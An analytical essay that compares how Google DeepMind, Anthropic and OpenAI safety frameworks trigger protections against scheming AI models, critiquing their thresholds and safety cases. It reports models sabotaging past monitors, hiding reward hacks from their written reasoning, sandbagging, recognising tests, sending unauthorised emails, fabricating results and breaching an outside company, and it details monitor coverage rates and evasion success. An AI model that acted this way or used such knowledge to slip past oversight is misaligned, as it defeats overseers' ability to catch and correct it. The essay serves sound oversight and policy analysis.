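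The company can accept the risk of a model at the tracked level if it judges either that its protections have sufficiently reduced the risk of significant harm or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that such harm would require. The second judgement can be enough on its own, even if the company has no evidence that its monitoring would stop the model.

It is strange to accept evidence of good propensities at the tracked level, because a model's reaching that level is a reason to trust such evidence less. A model gets there by being good at discovering facts about its situation and getting around oversight, and it would need the same abilities to behave well only while someone was testing it. Shah and Farquhar, of the company's own AGI safety team, are pessimistic about building tests that such a model could not fool. The evidence is still worth having, and a company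 that reads a model's internal activity may have more of it than behavioural tests can provide.

For each critical level, the company must set an alert threshold that warns it before a model reaches that level, and must add a safety case to its risk assessment. The framework requires neither at the tracked level. Both of the critical levels that cover misalignment concern AI research, so a model could become extremely good at deceiving its overseers without ever requiring a safety case, as long as it had not sped up or automated research enough to reach either level.

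The company uses two tiers to keep its process proportionate, reserving the heaviest process for the worst risks. That makes sense for weapons advice, where a model that helps with a small attack may be useless for a large one. The boundary is harder to draw for scheming, because a model that can "significantly" undermine human control might do moderate or enormous damage, depending on its access and how long it goes unnoticed.

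### What would happen to Halden's model

Suppose Halden replaced its own commitment with version 3.1, and its model then slipped 25 of 200 flaws past Monitor A. Under the old commitment, the model would lose access to the company's code that day. Under version 3.1, Halden would first have to decide whether 25 successes counted as "enough" stealth, and whether Monitor A was a "basic" oversight mechanism or something better.

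If Halden decided that the model had reached the tracked level, it would assess the risk before any high-risk internal use. It might then conclude, because the model had behaved well in a thousand ordinary audits, that the model was very unlikely to attempt sabotage. The model could keep editing the training code with no new monitor. Halden would have followed the policy at every step, and an outsider who knew the score of 25 could not show that it had broken the policy.

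The framework ties the full assessment to the first external release, although the company says it manages risk throughout development, as appropriate. Halden's model might well start work inside the company months before anyone outside could use it. High-risk internal use needs approval only once the model has reached a level, and the framework doesn't require anyone to check whether it has before that use begins.

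### What happened to the Gemini models

Google's publication record under version 2.0 started poorly. In late March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time and later the subject of the scheming inability case. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the usual safety report was missing. Critics said this broke public commitments that Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. In those first weeks, people outside Google had no safety report to help them judge whether the model was near any level in the framework.

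By November 2025, when Google released its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, the company was publishing framework results as a separate document. Misalignment was still an "exploratory approach" alongside four full risk domains. Under the version of the framework then in force, a high score on the stealth tests would not have obliged the company to do anything.

Much has changed since then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about four pages to the tracked level and roughly ten to a broader assessment of the risk of losing control of the model, including the assumptions that assessment depends on. A separate alignment assessment covers whether the model cheats, exploits loopholes in its instructions or exceeds its authority. The chapter on weapons also considers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

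The broader assessment resembles what version 3.1 requires for a model at the tracked level. Google can also do one for a model below that level, so doing one for Argon does not amount to declaring that Argon has reached it. The distinction matters little in practice if Google now does this work for every leading model. It would matter a lot if Google later stopped, because outsiders would need to know whether the framework required it to continue.

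Google is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. By that finding, Argon has not set off the acceleration trigger. Google could therefore judge the risk from scheming without the safety case that a critical level would require, however stealthy the model was.

No later version seems to have changed these rules. Google DeepMind's published list of versions ends with 3.1, and the October Argon report still assesses the model against tracked and critical levels.

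### Evidence about reading the model's reasoning

Results from the Gemini models also bear on the company's preferred safeguard. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from the Argon report on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In a small training run separate from any production model, Google let training put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

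At the start, 11.2 percent of the reward hacks were silent, meaning that the model did not mention them in its reasoning. By the end the figure was 36.4 percent. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent over the same period. If the hacks themselves became that much more common, then the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence in the other run. But it comes from one small run, and reward hacking is not the same as scheming. A developer can also avoid much of the problem by not training on the reasoning.

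Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, scoring better than any current model on the CoTControl benchmark. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. A developer who relies on reading a model's reasoning would want to know about this skill before putting the model to work, even though a model that has it is not necessarily using it to hide anything.

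These findings partly support the company's decision to stop calling the monitor an effective mitigation. They also make it harder to understand why the company removed Level 2, which covered models that monitoring could not contain.

### Applying the five questions

An outsider would struggle to tell from Google DeepMind's text whether a model has met the trigger, because "enough", "basic" and "significantly" all need interpretation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, objects to this vagueness. The framework's disclosure clause doesn't help either, since the company aims to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but makes no such promise for the tracked level. The detailed Argon report goes well beyond that clause, but another model could receive a shorter report without breaking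 the framework.

The policy also doesn't specify a test or a score. It cites the paper by Phuong and colleagues only in a footnote to its definition of a safety case, which it doesn't require at this level. The company could easily have written that a model reaches the tracked level if it passes a given number of the five stealth tests and the eleven awareness tests. It may have good reasons not to, since tests go out of date and developers could train towards a published pass mark. Without a threshold, though, the company can decide what the scores mean after seeing them.

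There is a partial safety margin, because "cannot rule out" is a cautious standard and the tracked level can itself serve as an early warning for more dangerous capabilities. The company also uses early-warning tests to judge how near a model is to the tracked level. But it has promised an alert threshold only for critical levels, and it may raise that threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable. It has given no new figures to replace the sixfold and three-month ones from 2024.

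The company describes what it will consider when judging replacement evidence, but not how strong that evidence must be. It can accept its existing security measures if they match those that other developers apply to similar models. If every developer protected its models badly, Google could therefore satisfy the clause by doing the same.

The best part of the text is its default, which holds back external releases and high-risk internal uses of a model at the tracked level until "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. An unfinished assessment should therefore delay them. Version 2.0 named the company's AGI Safety Council and two other councils as examples of who would decide. Version 3.1 refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but names no body. Further development can continue in any case, so a company that found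 its defences inadequate could keep training the model's successor.

### The case for flexibility

The company defends this looseness mainly by saying that it cannot always anticipate which protections will suit models more capable than today's, so it reserves the right to choose specific protections when a model reaches a level. It adds that some of its judgements will be subjective because the science of risk assessment is still developing, and that it must balance safety with innovation.

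The history of its framework supports the first point. If the company had committed in February 2025 to one kind of chain-of-thought monitor, it might now be maintaining a safeguard that its newer models could partly evade. It was right to leave room to replace the monitor. That argument doesn't extend to the standard a replacement has to meet, because a minimum catch rate in a control evaluation would apply to any monitor the company chose.

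Another defence is that some protections achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them. This is persuasive for the security of model weights, since a thief who cannot steal Google's model may steal a similar one elsewhere. It is less persuasive for scheming by a model inside the company. Google's monitoring could stop its own model from corrupting the company's training data even if no other developer monitored its models, although it would not protect against a rival's model that escaped.

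Critics who want every detail settled in advance ask for more than anyone can sensibly write, but the company could meet the stronger part of their objection with material it has already published. It could restore the control evaluation from version 2.0 as a requirement at the tracked level, state the share of attacks that its safeguards must catch, and bring back Level 2 for models that defeat those safeguards. Evidence about propensity could still count in the model's favour, but the company would also have to show that it would catch the model if that evidence were wrong.

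## A proxy trigger: automated AI research at Anthropic

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for evidence about a model's goals only once the model could do a junior researcher's job or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that was still a mediocre researcher could meet Google DeepMind's trigger for scheming without meeting Anthropic's. Anthropic had started with a different trigger, and it replaced this one soon after its models came close to meeting it.

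### Version 1.0: a precise test with ill-fitting protections

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would move up to ASL-3 if it could substantially help people cause a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic specified a test and a score for the second ability.

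The test was a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. Anthropic gave five examples as placeholders. In one, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that stole customers' access keys, and in another, write a worm that spread to poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

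This was a cautious rule. A model that succeeds on only 10 percent of its tries will pass a given task with probability:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

A model that failed nine times out of ten at each of the five tasks would have about a 77 percent chance of passing three or more, so it would probably still have set off the trigger.

Anthropic could later decide that the tests had been too strict, but it had to pause training while it investigated. It also had to write new tests and amend the policy, with its board's approval, before resuming. Halden's stricter promise works much the same way.

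The protections suited the trigger less well. Anthropic had to guard an ASL-3 model against theft and show that experts could not get catastrophic help from it. It would also log internal use and watch for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world. But it did not have to show anything about the model's goals. An affirmative case that a model would not try to undermine safety measures appeared only in a sketch of ASL-4.

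### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: the junior researcher

In October 2024 Anthropic introduced a new threshold, which a model would reach by fully automating the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or by dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capabilities. The company wrote that it expected to require a strong affirmative case about models pursuing misaligned goals at that threshold. It put off specifying the details until its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

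Version 2.1 supplied some of those details in March 2025. Anthropic split the threshold in two and called the junior researcher's level AI R&D-4. At that level, Anthropic "will develop" an affirmative case that identifies the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would draw, where relevant, on evidence about capabilities and alignment, and on safeguards such as monitoring. The next level, AI R&D-5, covered dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic roughly estimated that this meant effective compute growing about 1,000-fold in a year, compared with the usual 35-fold.

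An expectation had thus become a promise, with a short list of contents. The word "strong" disappeared, however, and Anthropic did not define "acceptable".

AI R&D-4 also required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects model weights from theft. But when Anthropic narrowed that standard in May 2025 (version 2.2), it explained that the dangers at AI R&D-4 generally involve AI systems committing sabotage inside the company and do not depend on stolen weights. Protecting weights from theft does little to prevent such sabotage, so the affirmative case was the only part of the requirement that addressed the main danger.

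AI R&D-4 set a lower bar than replacing a whole research team, but it was still a proxy. A model might be unable to plan a week of experiments but still be very good at hiding a flaw in one file.

### What Anthropic loosened on the way

Version 2.0 turned self-replication from a trigger into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would need further tests and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically need stronger protections. Anthropic said it did not think the replication abilities it had originally described called for ASL-3 protections. That may well be right, since those protections had mostly concerned theft and misuse. But the change removed the only trigger for danger from the model itself that had a score.

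The company also stopped naming its tests in advance. Instead, it would argue that each model was sufficiently far from every threshold, based on an analysis of the threats, test results, a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities, and an informal forecast of further progress. Anthropic does not mention models that fail on purpose in any of these steps. It also calls this argument an "affirmative case", although it is the kind of inability argument that the affirmative case about misaligned goals was supposed to replace.

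Anthropic's defence was that fixed tests can miss new dangers or turn out too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The policy's first year partly supports this. Anthropic replaced its placeholder autonomy tasks with better ones, but had to list the change among its possible lapses because the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It also reported that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.

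The same list also supports making specific promises. Anthropic could identify these lapses because it had written down a deadline, a set of tasks and a standard of effort. The revised policy let it swap its tasks freely and extended the time between full assessments from three months to six.

Version 2.1 also dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic now thought this added needless complexity, because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and it promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. The point about groups is sensible, but the old promise set a deadline that came before the dangerous model, and Anthropic can keep the new one by reconsidering the list without adding a test for misaligned goals.

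One addition had the opposite effect: if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Uncertainty could therefore trigger AI R&D-4, as well as demonstrated capability, and Anthropic soon had reason to doubt that its models were far enough below the threshold.

### Ruling out the junior researcher

In late 2025, Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.5. It promised to write a sabotage risk report, meeting the AI R&D-4 standard, for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Which models this covers depends on the exact wording. Anthropic initially left out "frontier" when it restated the promise in the Opus 4.6 system card, then restored it on 10 February 2026. On Anthropic's policy page, the promise covers models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5, which leaves more room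 for judgement.

In February the company determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold either, but its automated tests were no longer much help in deciding. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model quotes the system card's finding that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them, meaning that it scored too well for the results to rule anything out. In a test of making low-level code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with one experimental setup, exceeding that test's threshold of 300-fold, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. The speed-up was more than twice what the model managed with the standard setup, so the standard setup had badly understated its ability.

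The determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that three months of improvements to its tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. They said it struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and to understand the organisation's priorities. But their median estimate was that it had doubled productivity.

Sixteen people is a small sample. If they had been a random selection of staff, a result of zero would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with about 17 percent of staff believing the opposite:

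1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17 percent

A larger survey would have narrowed this range, but it would still have measured opinions about research work. The employees were not judging whether the model could deceive them, which is the ability that matters most for scheming.

Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" where the margin to the threshold was unclear, and thought it highly likely that models could cross the threshold in the near future. On a strict reading, its own rule about doubt should have applied, because it is hard to show that an unclear margin is sufficient.

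In practice Anthropic did much of what the rule would have required, because it wrote the report to the AI R&D-4 standard. The main difference was that if the report had been late or weak, Anthropic would have broken a promise in a system card but not its main policy. The timing could also have been better. Anthropic used the model internally before releasing it and published the report only after the release, even though it thought a substantial part of the danger came from using the model inside the company.

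### What the sabotage risk report argued

In October 2025, Anthropic had published a report on older models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The announcement describes it as practice for obligations that might arise later. The Opus 4.6 report has the same purpose and reaches a similar conclusion, that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible", without putting a number on it.

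Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The definition includes honest mistakes, so it is broader than scheming. But the report's main concern is whether the model has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which it would pursue across many situations while hiding them.

Anthropic offered two kinds of evidence that the model had no such goals. The first was about how the model was made. Earlier Claude models had been widely used without warning signs, and Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor in training and ability. Anthropic also thought its training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power. To check, it had Opus 4.5 rate nearly all of them from 0 to 100 for this risk, and none scored above 18. A model's opinion of tasks used to train its successor is weak evidence,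 but Anthropic presented it only as a supplement to its researchers' intuition.

The second kind came from studying the finished model. Anthropic found some bad behaviour, including sending unauthorised emails to complete a task and making up results when a tool failed, and attributed most of it to eagerness to finish assigned work. It found no sign of a hidden goal, even when researchers suppressed internal activity that might lead the model to believe it was being tested.

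The remaining two claims were about what the model could not do. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from an assessment like this one. It also argued that the model was too limited in long-term planning, and in reasoning without writing its steps down, to get ambitious sabotage past the company's security and monitoring.

### From too weak to do harm to too weak to fool the tests

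Two of the four claims were still inability claims, and the other two depended on them, because a clean assessment would mean little if the model could have hidden its goals. Anthropic acknowledged that the limits of the model's capabilities "play a central role" in many of its arguments. These limits usually supported the arguments indirectly, by giving the company confidence that a simple monitor or an alignment test would catch bad behaviour.

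The best measurement of this inability came from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model must complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 percent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, a higher rate than that of recent models. Anthropic concluded that a similarly skilled model with a real hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught.

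That is reasonable for a model that has to succeed repeatedly. If every failure exposed it, its chance of succeeding three times in a row would be:

0.18^3 ≈ 0.6 percent

The 18 percent score is much less reassuring about a single act, which would succeed nearly one time in five. Under Halden's illustrative commitment, inability stops counting as a safety argument at 20 successes out of 200, or 10 percent. The tasks are different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 18 percent is not obviously low.

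Anthropic itself said the test did not provide strong evidence. The company had no human results for comparison and had not trained the model to do its best. A second test was meant to show whether the model could misbehave so rarely that no test would catch it. The researchers got such poor effort out of the model that they had little confidence in the result.

The possibility of sandbagging makes the reasoning partly circular. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 to do well at mathematics and programming, so it thought the model was unlikely to hold back on those tests. It could not say the same of the sabotage tests, so there it relied on its expectation that the model had no dangerous goals and therefore no reason to hold back. But it needed the sabotage tests to support the claim that the model could not hide such goals. The record of earlier models is separate evidence, so the reasoning is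 not entirely circular, but the argument depends on that record more than it first appears to.

Anthropic also cited less direct evidence. The model still made careless mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files, and Anthropic argued that such a clumsy model could hardly keep a secret through thousands of monitored interactions. The published version omits some of the supporting detail to protect intellectual property. In another test, researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that it was not hiding a code in its wording.

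The company's monitoring could not have supported the conclusion without these limits on the model. An automated monitor read at least 10 percent of most employees' prompts to Anthropic's coding tool, after the fact. At exactly 10 percent, a single suspicious prompt would have a 90 percent chance of escaping the monitor's attention altogether. With 20 such prompts, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is:

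1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent

The monitor must then recognise any sabotage in what it has read. Anthropic had not tested its monitors end to end, but it also required people to review code before it entered the shared codebase. Anthropic listed eight ways that sabotage might lead to catastrophe in a table. It rated monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection against five of them and weak protection against the other three. It rated the model's lack of bad intentions as moderate or strong protection against all eight.

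This is a better safety case than one that only says the model is too weak, because it combines several kinds of evidence and a reader can see how much depends on each. But it matters just as much here to state when inability will stop counting as evidence, and Anthropic did not. It called Opus 4.6's improvement at hidden side tasks "concerning" but judged that it did not reach the level that would undermine the other conclusions, without saying what score would mark that level.

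### What outside reviewers said

METR reviewed both reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full draft as well as the redacted one, so the reviewers could see what was withheld from the public. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the conclusion unsurprising but the precedent important. It described the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. Google DeepMind's researchers published their inability case for Gemini the same year, but the Anthropic report covered much more than inability.

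In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Opus 4.6, METR judged that the evidence was generally clearly represented, though more analysis would have improved some parts. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version. In March, METR (2026) recommended that readers use its review of the February version, which was the report it had originally received. This was sensible because, although revising a safety case in response to a reviewer improves it, outsiders also need to know how good it was before the review.

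Anthropic did not need the reviewers' permission to deploy Opus 4.6. The model was already in public use when METR received the February version, and the policy did not require Anthropic to withdraw it if the reviewers disagreed.

### Version 3: a better trigger and a weaker duty

Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the entire industry, and wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This change had a precedent in version 2.1, where a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause, which caused a separate dispute.

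Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold that it first called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and by July had renamed "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". This is Anthropic's doubt trigger for heavily used systems that could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. To meet it, a system must have access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge.

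This is a much better trigger for scheming than the junior-researcher one. It includes deception and takes account of access, and a model that is poor at research could meet it.

The duty attached to it is weaker. Version 2.1 would have required Anthropic to develop an affirmative case. Under version 3, "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, but Anthropic lists this as an industry-wide recommendation. In its own plans, it promises only disclosure. It expects to meet the recommendation too, but says it can't guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

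That reason is honest, but it is an odd reason to weaken the duty. As a model gets better at manipulating tests, its developer should demand more evidence before using it.

The recommendation also lets developers rely on a model's inability for a long time. If the danger is merely plausible when a developer first has to make the case, the case "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations." As the danger gets harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to include some combination of restricted access, monitoring, evidence about the model's tendencies, and tests showing that the model cannot commit irreversible sabotage. Inability can therefore still be part of the later case, and Anthropic does not say when a developer must stop using it.

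### A higher bar for automated research

Automated research remains a separate threshold, but a much higher one than AI R&D-4. Anthropic has had trouble defining it and changed the definition in both April and July. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it met if AI progress reached twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, provided that automation was plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seemed likely.

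By July, Anthropic had decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it by the same amount, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This makes sense for detecting runaway self-improvement, which is what the company wants the threshold to do. It would be a serious gap in a trigger for scheming, since models might by then be writing most of the code and running most of the experiments, so the sabotage threshold has to cover that situation.

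At the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that developers have not trained dangerous goals into their models, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. It adds that developers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Its own plans include keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development, and testing its auditing methods against red teams.

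Anthropic's firmest remaining promises to delay apply only to models above the higher threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it has a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. It makes no promise to delay at the sabotage threshold, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

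### Risk Reports

Anthropic does firmly promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all its public models, along with any internal model that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report. It must also explain whether Anthropic believes it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting its own recommendations. In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic extended its analysis of sabotage to other versions of its models, including a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and one for government customers.

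This arrangement fixes some of the faults of the old one. A company that must regularly state whether it has crossed a line can't stay silent about a doubtful case, and the duty no longer depends on a survey about junior researchers. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model too. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the risks are significantly greater. A saboteur could do a lot in that month, and also in the time Anthropic takes to reach that determination.

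Anthropic's rules require outside review only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and its redactions would prevent readers from judging the risk, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Reviewers in these cases may have no financial stake in the company and must be free to publish their criticisms. At least 200 employees must also receive the full report. These protections are useful, but the sabotage threshold does not by itself trigger outside review, even though this is where a company most needs someone to question its reading of the evidence.

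### Would the February argument work for newer models?

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do much complicated reasoning without writing it down. Several findings from later in 2026 suggest that Anthropic could not simply repeat that argument. Its interpretability team has since reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at doing such reasoning without writing it down.

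Anthropic had also judged that it was adequately managing the problem of models recognising tests, but warned that this would get harder. In many of its later audits, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 suspected they were being tested and this affected their choices, so a clean audit of these models is weaker evidence.

The argument from earlier models may be weakening too. It assumes that each model is similar enough to the last for the last one's good record to be evidence about the new one. If the difference peralice found between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 holds up, how a model responds to tests can change in important ways between consecutive versions.

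This means that Anthropic would need to rely more on monitoring, which it rated in February as no better than moderate, or on evidence about goals that does not depend on the model being easy to read. It does not show that the newer models have dangerous goals. If the company had said in February how much unwritten reasoning or test recognition would invalidate its case, readers could now check whether the newer models have passed that point.

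### The old and new texts compared

The answers to the five questions differ across the three main versions. The table covers only each version's trigger for danger from the model itself, which for version 3.4 is the sabotage threshold.

| Question | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider tell? | Yes, with the test results | Only by knowing a junior researcher's work at Anthropic | Hardly, but Anthropic must publish its own view |
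| Test and score? | Half the tasks, each passed once in ten tries | None for AI R&D-4 | None |
| Safety margin? | A sixfold buffer | "Sufficiently" far below; doubt counts as crossing | The danger need only be plausible |
| Replacement evidence? | None about goals | An affirmative case that risks are acceptable | A "strong argument", as a recommendation |
| Who decides, and what if it isn't ready? | Training pauses; the board must approve changed tests | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; restrictions, defined mainly for security and misuse | The same two people; no automatic delay |

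Version 2.1 answered the last question less fully than it appears to. Anthropic promised to restrict a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and set out when it would withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training. But it tied those rules to the security and misuse standards, and noted that meeting the security standard alone was enough to continue training. It did not say what would happen if a model reached AI R&D-4 and the security was ready but the affirmative case was not.

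Under version 1.0, Halden would have had to test whether its model, with its 25 successes out of 200, could copy itself, and if so, protect it from theft. Under version 2.1, Halden would have had to ask whether the model could replace a junior researcher. If it clearly could not, Halden would not have had to make any argument about the model's goals, however good the model was at sabotage.

Under version 3.4, Halden would have to take the result seriously, because a model that edits training code and can slip flaws past a monitor could plausibly do lasting damage. Halden would have to describe the danger and its monitoring in its next Risk Report, and readers would learn much more than under either earlier version. But the model could keep editing the training code while Halden wrote the report, and could continue afterwards if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer found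 the risk acceptable.

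## Deferred, numerical and missing triggers: OpenAI, xAI, Meta and others

OpenAI has named several abilities that a scheming model would need, but has put off deciding what level of them would be too dangerous. xAI set an exact limit in 2025, but the limit was on how often its models lie under pressure, not on these abilities. Meta's 2025 policy did not cover danger from the model itself.

### OpenAI's first framework

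In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. One category, model autonomy, covered danger from the model itself. A model would rate critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal human instruction, steal its own weights, or carry out AI research entirely by itself. Under this framework, OpenAI would not release a model rated above medium risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

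OpenAI also said it would need dependable evidence that a model with a critical capability was aligned well enough not to start critical-level tasks unless someone told it to. Anthropic had asked for something similar three months earlier with its affirmative case. OpenAI did not say what would make the evidence dependable. Deception was not a factor in the autonomy ratings, so a model that was very good at deception but bad at research and at copying itself could have rated low.

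### From a tracked category to a research category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the earlier version in April 2025, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level with duties attached. Model autonomy is no longer a tracked category. Its AI research component moved into self-improvement, and most of the rest moved into a new list of research categories, which OpenAI thought might pose severe risks but did not yet track. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names five of them: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks.

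"Undermining safeguards" is close to a description of scheming. It includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the models meant to monitor them, and planting vulnerabilities in the safeguards' code. A version of Halden's model that slipped flaws into its monitoring system would fit the category well.

But OpenAI set no level of this ability that would require it to act. It did say, in outline, that if a model was already High or Critical in a tracked area and could also sandbag or undermine safeguards, the case for its safeguards would have to hold up anyway. That is a sensible requirement, but without a threshold, OpenAI can decide after each test whether the model has the ability.

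A research category can become a tracked one if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Of these criteria, measurability is the hardest for scheming to meet. OpenAI said it was working on threat models and tests for the research categories, but it set no date for finishing them. It could therefore put off tracking sandbagging indefinitely by not finishing the test for it.

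Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), strongly objected to the demotion of long-range autonomy and replication. OpenAI considered these risks too immature to track, but Mowshowitz argued that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that a new benchmark showed models were close to replicating themselves. The objection was weaker for sandbagging, which nobody could measure well in early 2025, but it is stronger now that OpenAI has built tests of whether its models can sandbag without its monitors detecting it.

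### Protections against misalignment, triggered by hacking skill

OpenAI did promise protections against a misaligned model, but Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that only the cybersecurity category triggers them. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

This is a proxy trigger, like Anthropic's junior researcher trigger. It makes some sense, since a misaligned model that can break into computers has more ways to do harm and to escape its controls. But it is a poor proxy for the risk of sabotage by a model that already has access. Halden's model doesn't need to break into anything, because Halden has given it the training code to edit.

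The framework describes the replacement evidence fairly well. OpenAI could argue, for example, that a model applies human values in unfamiliar settings and shows very few signs of deception or scheming, that oversight would catch the model's misaligned actions, or that the system around the model leaves it no way to cause severe harm. These overlap with the trustworthiness and control arguments that Clymer and colleagues described. Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI never states how much assurance it needs, so it hasn't committed to much. The list does limit which arguments OpenAI can use, but without a minimum level of assurance, almost any model could meet the standard.

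### Astra sets off the cybersecurity trigger

The proxy was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on very hard hacking problems in an evaluation. On 7 August OpenAI also determined that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it collected more evidence of alignment.

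OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, gave another reason for the slowdown. He told the journalist Alex Heath, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August it did not present its pause as fulfilling that promise, and some Astra training and testing continued in environments that met its new security rules. So it is unclear whether the framework made OpenAI pause or whether the breach alone would have. Either way, OpenAI delayed its work at considerable cost, which critics of voluntary commitments had reason to doubt a company would do.

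OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and released the model two days later. One test behind the self-improvement rating used 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix in OpenAI's research experiments. Astra solved 78 percent, which was under OpenAI's threshold for High. If self-improvement had been OpenAI's only trigger for addressing misalignment, as automated research is for Google DeepMind's safety cases, Astra would not have met it.

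### The evidence that Astra would not misbehave

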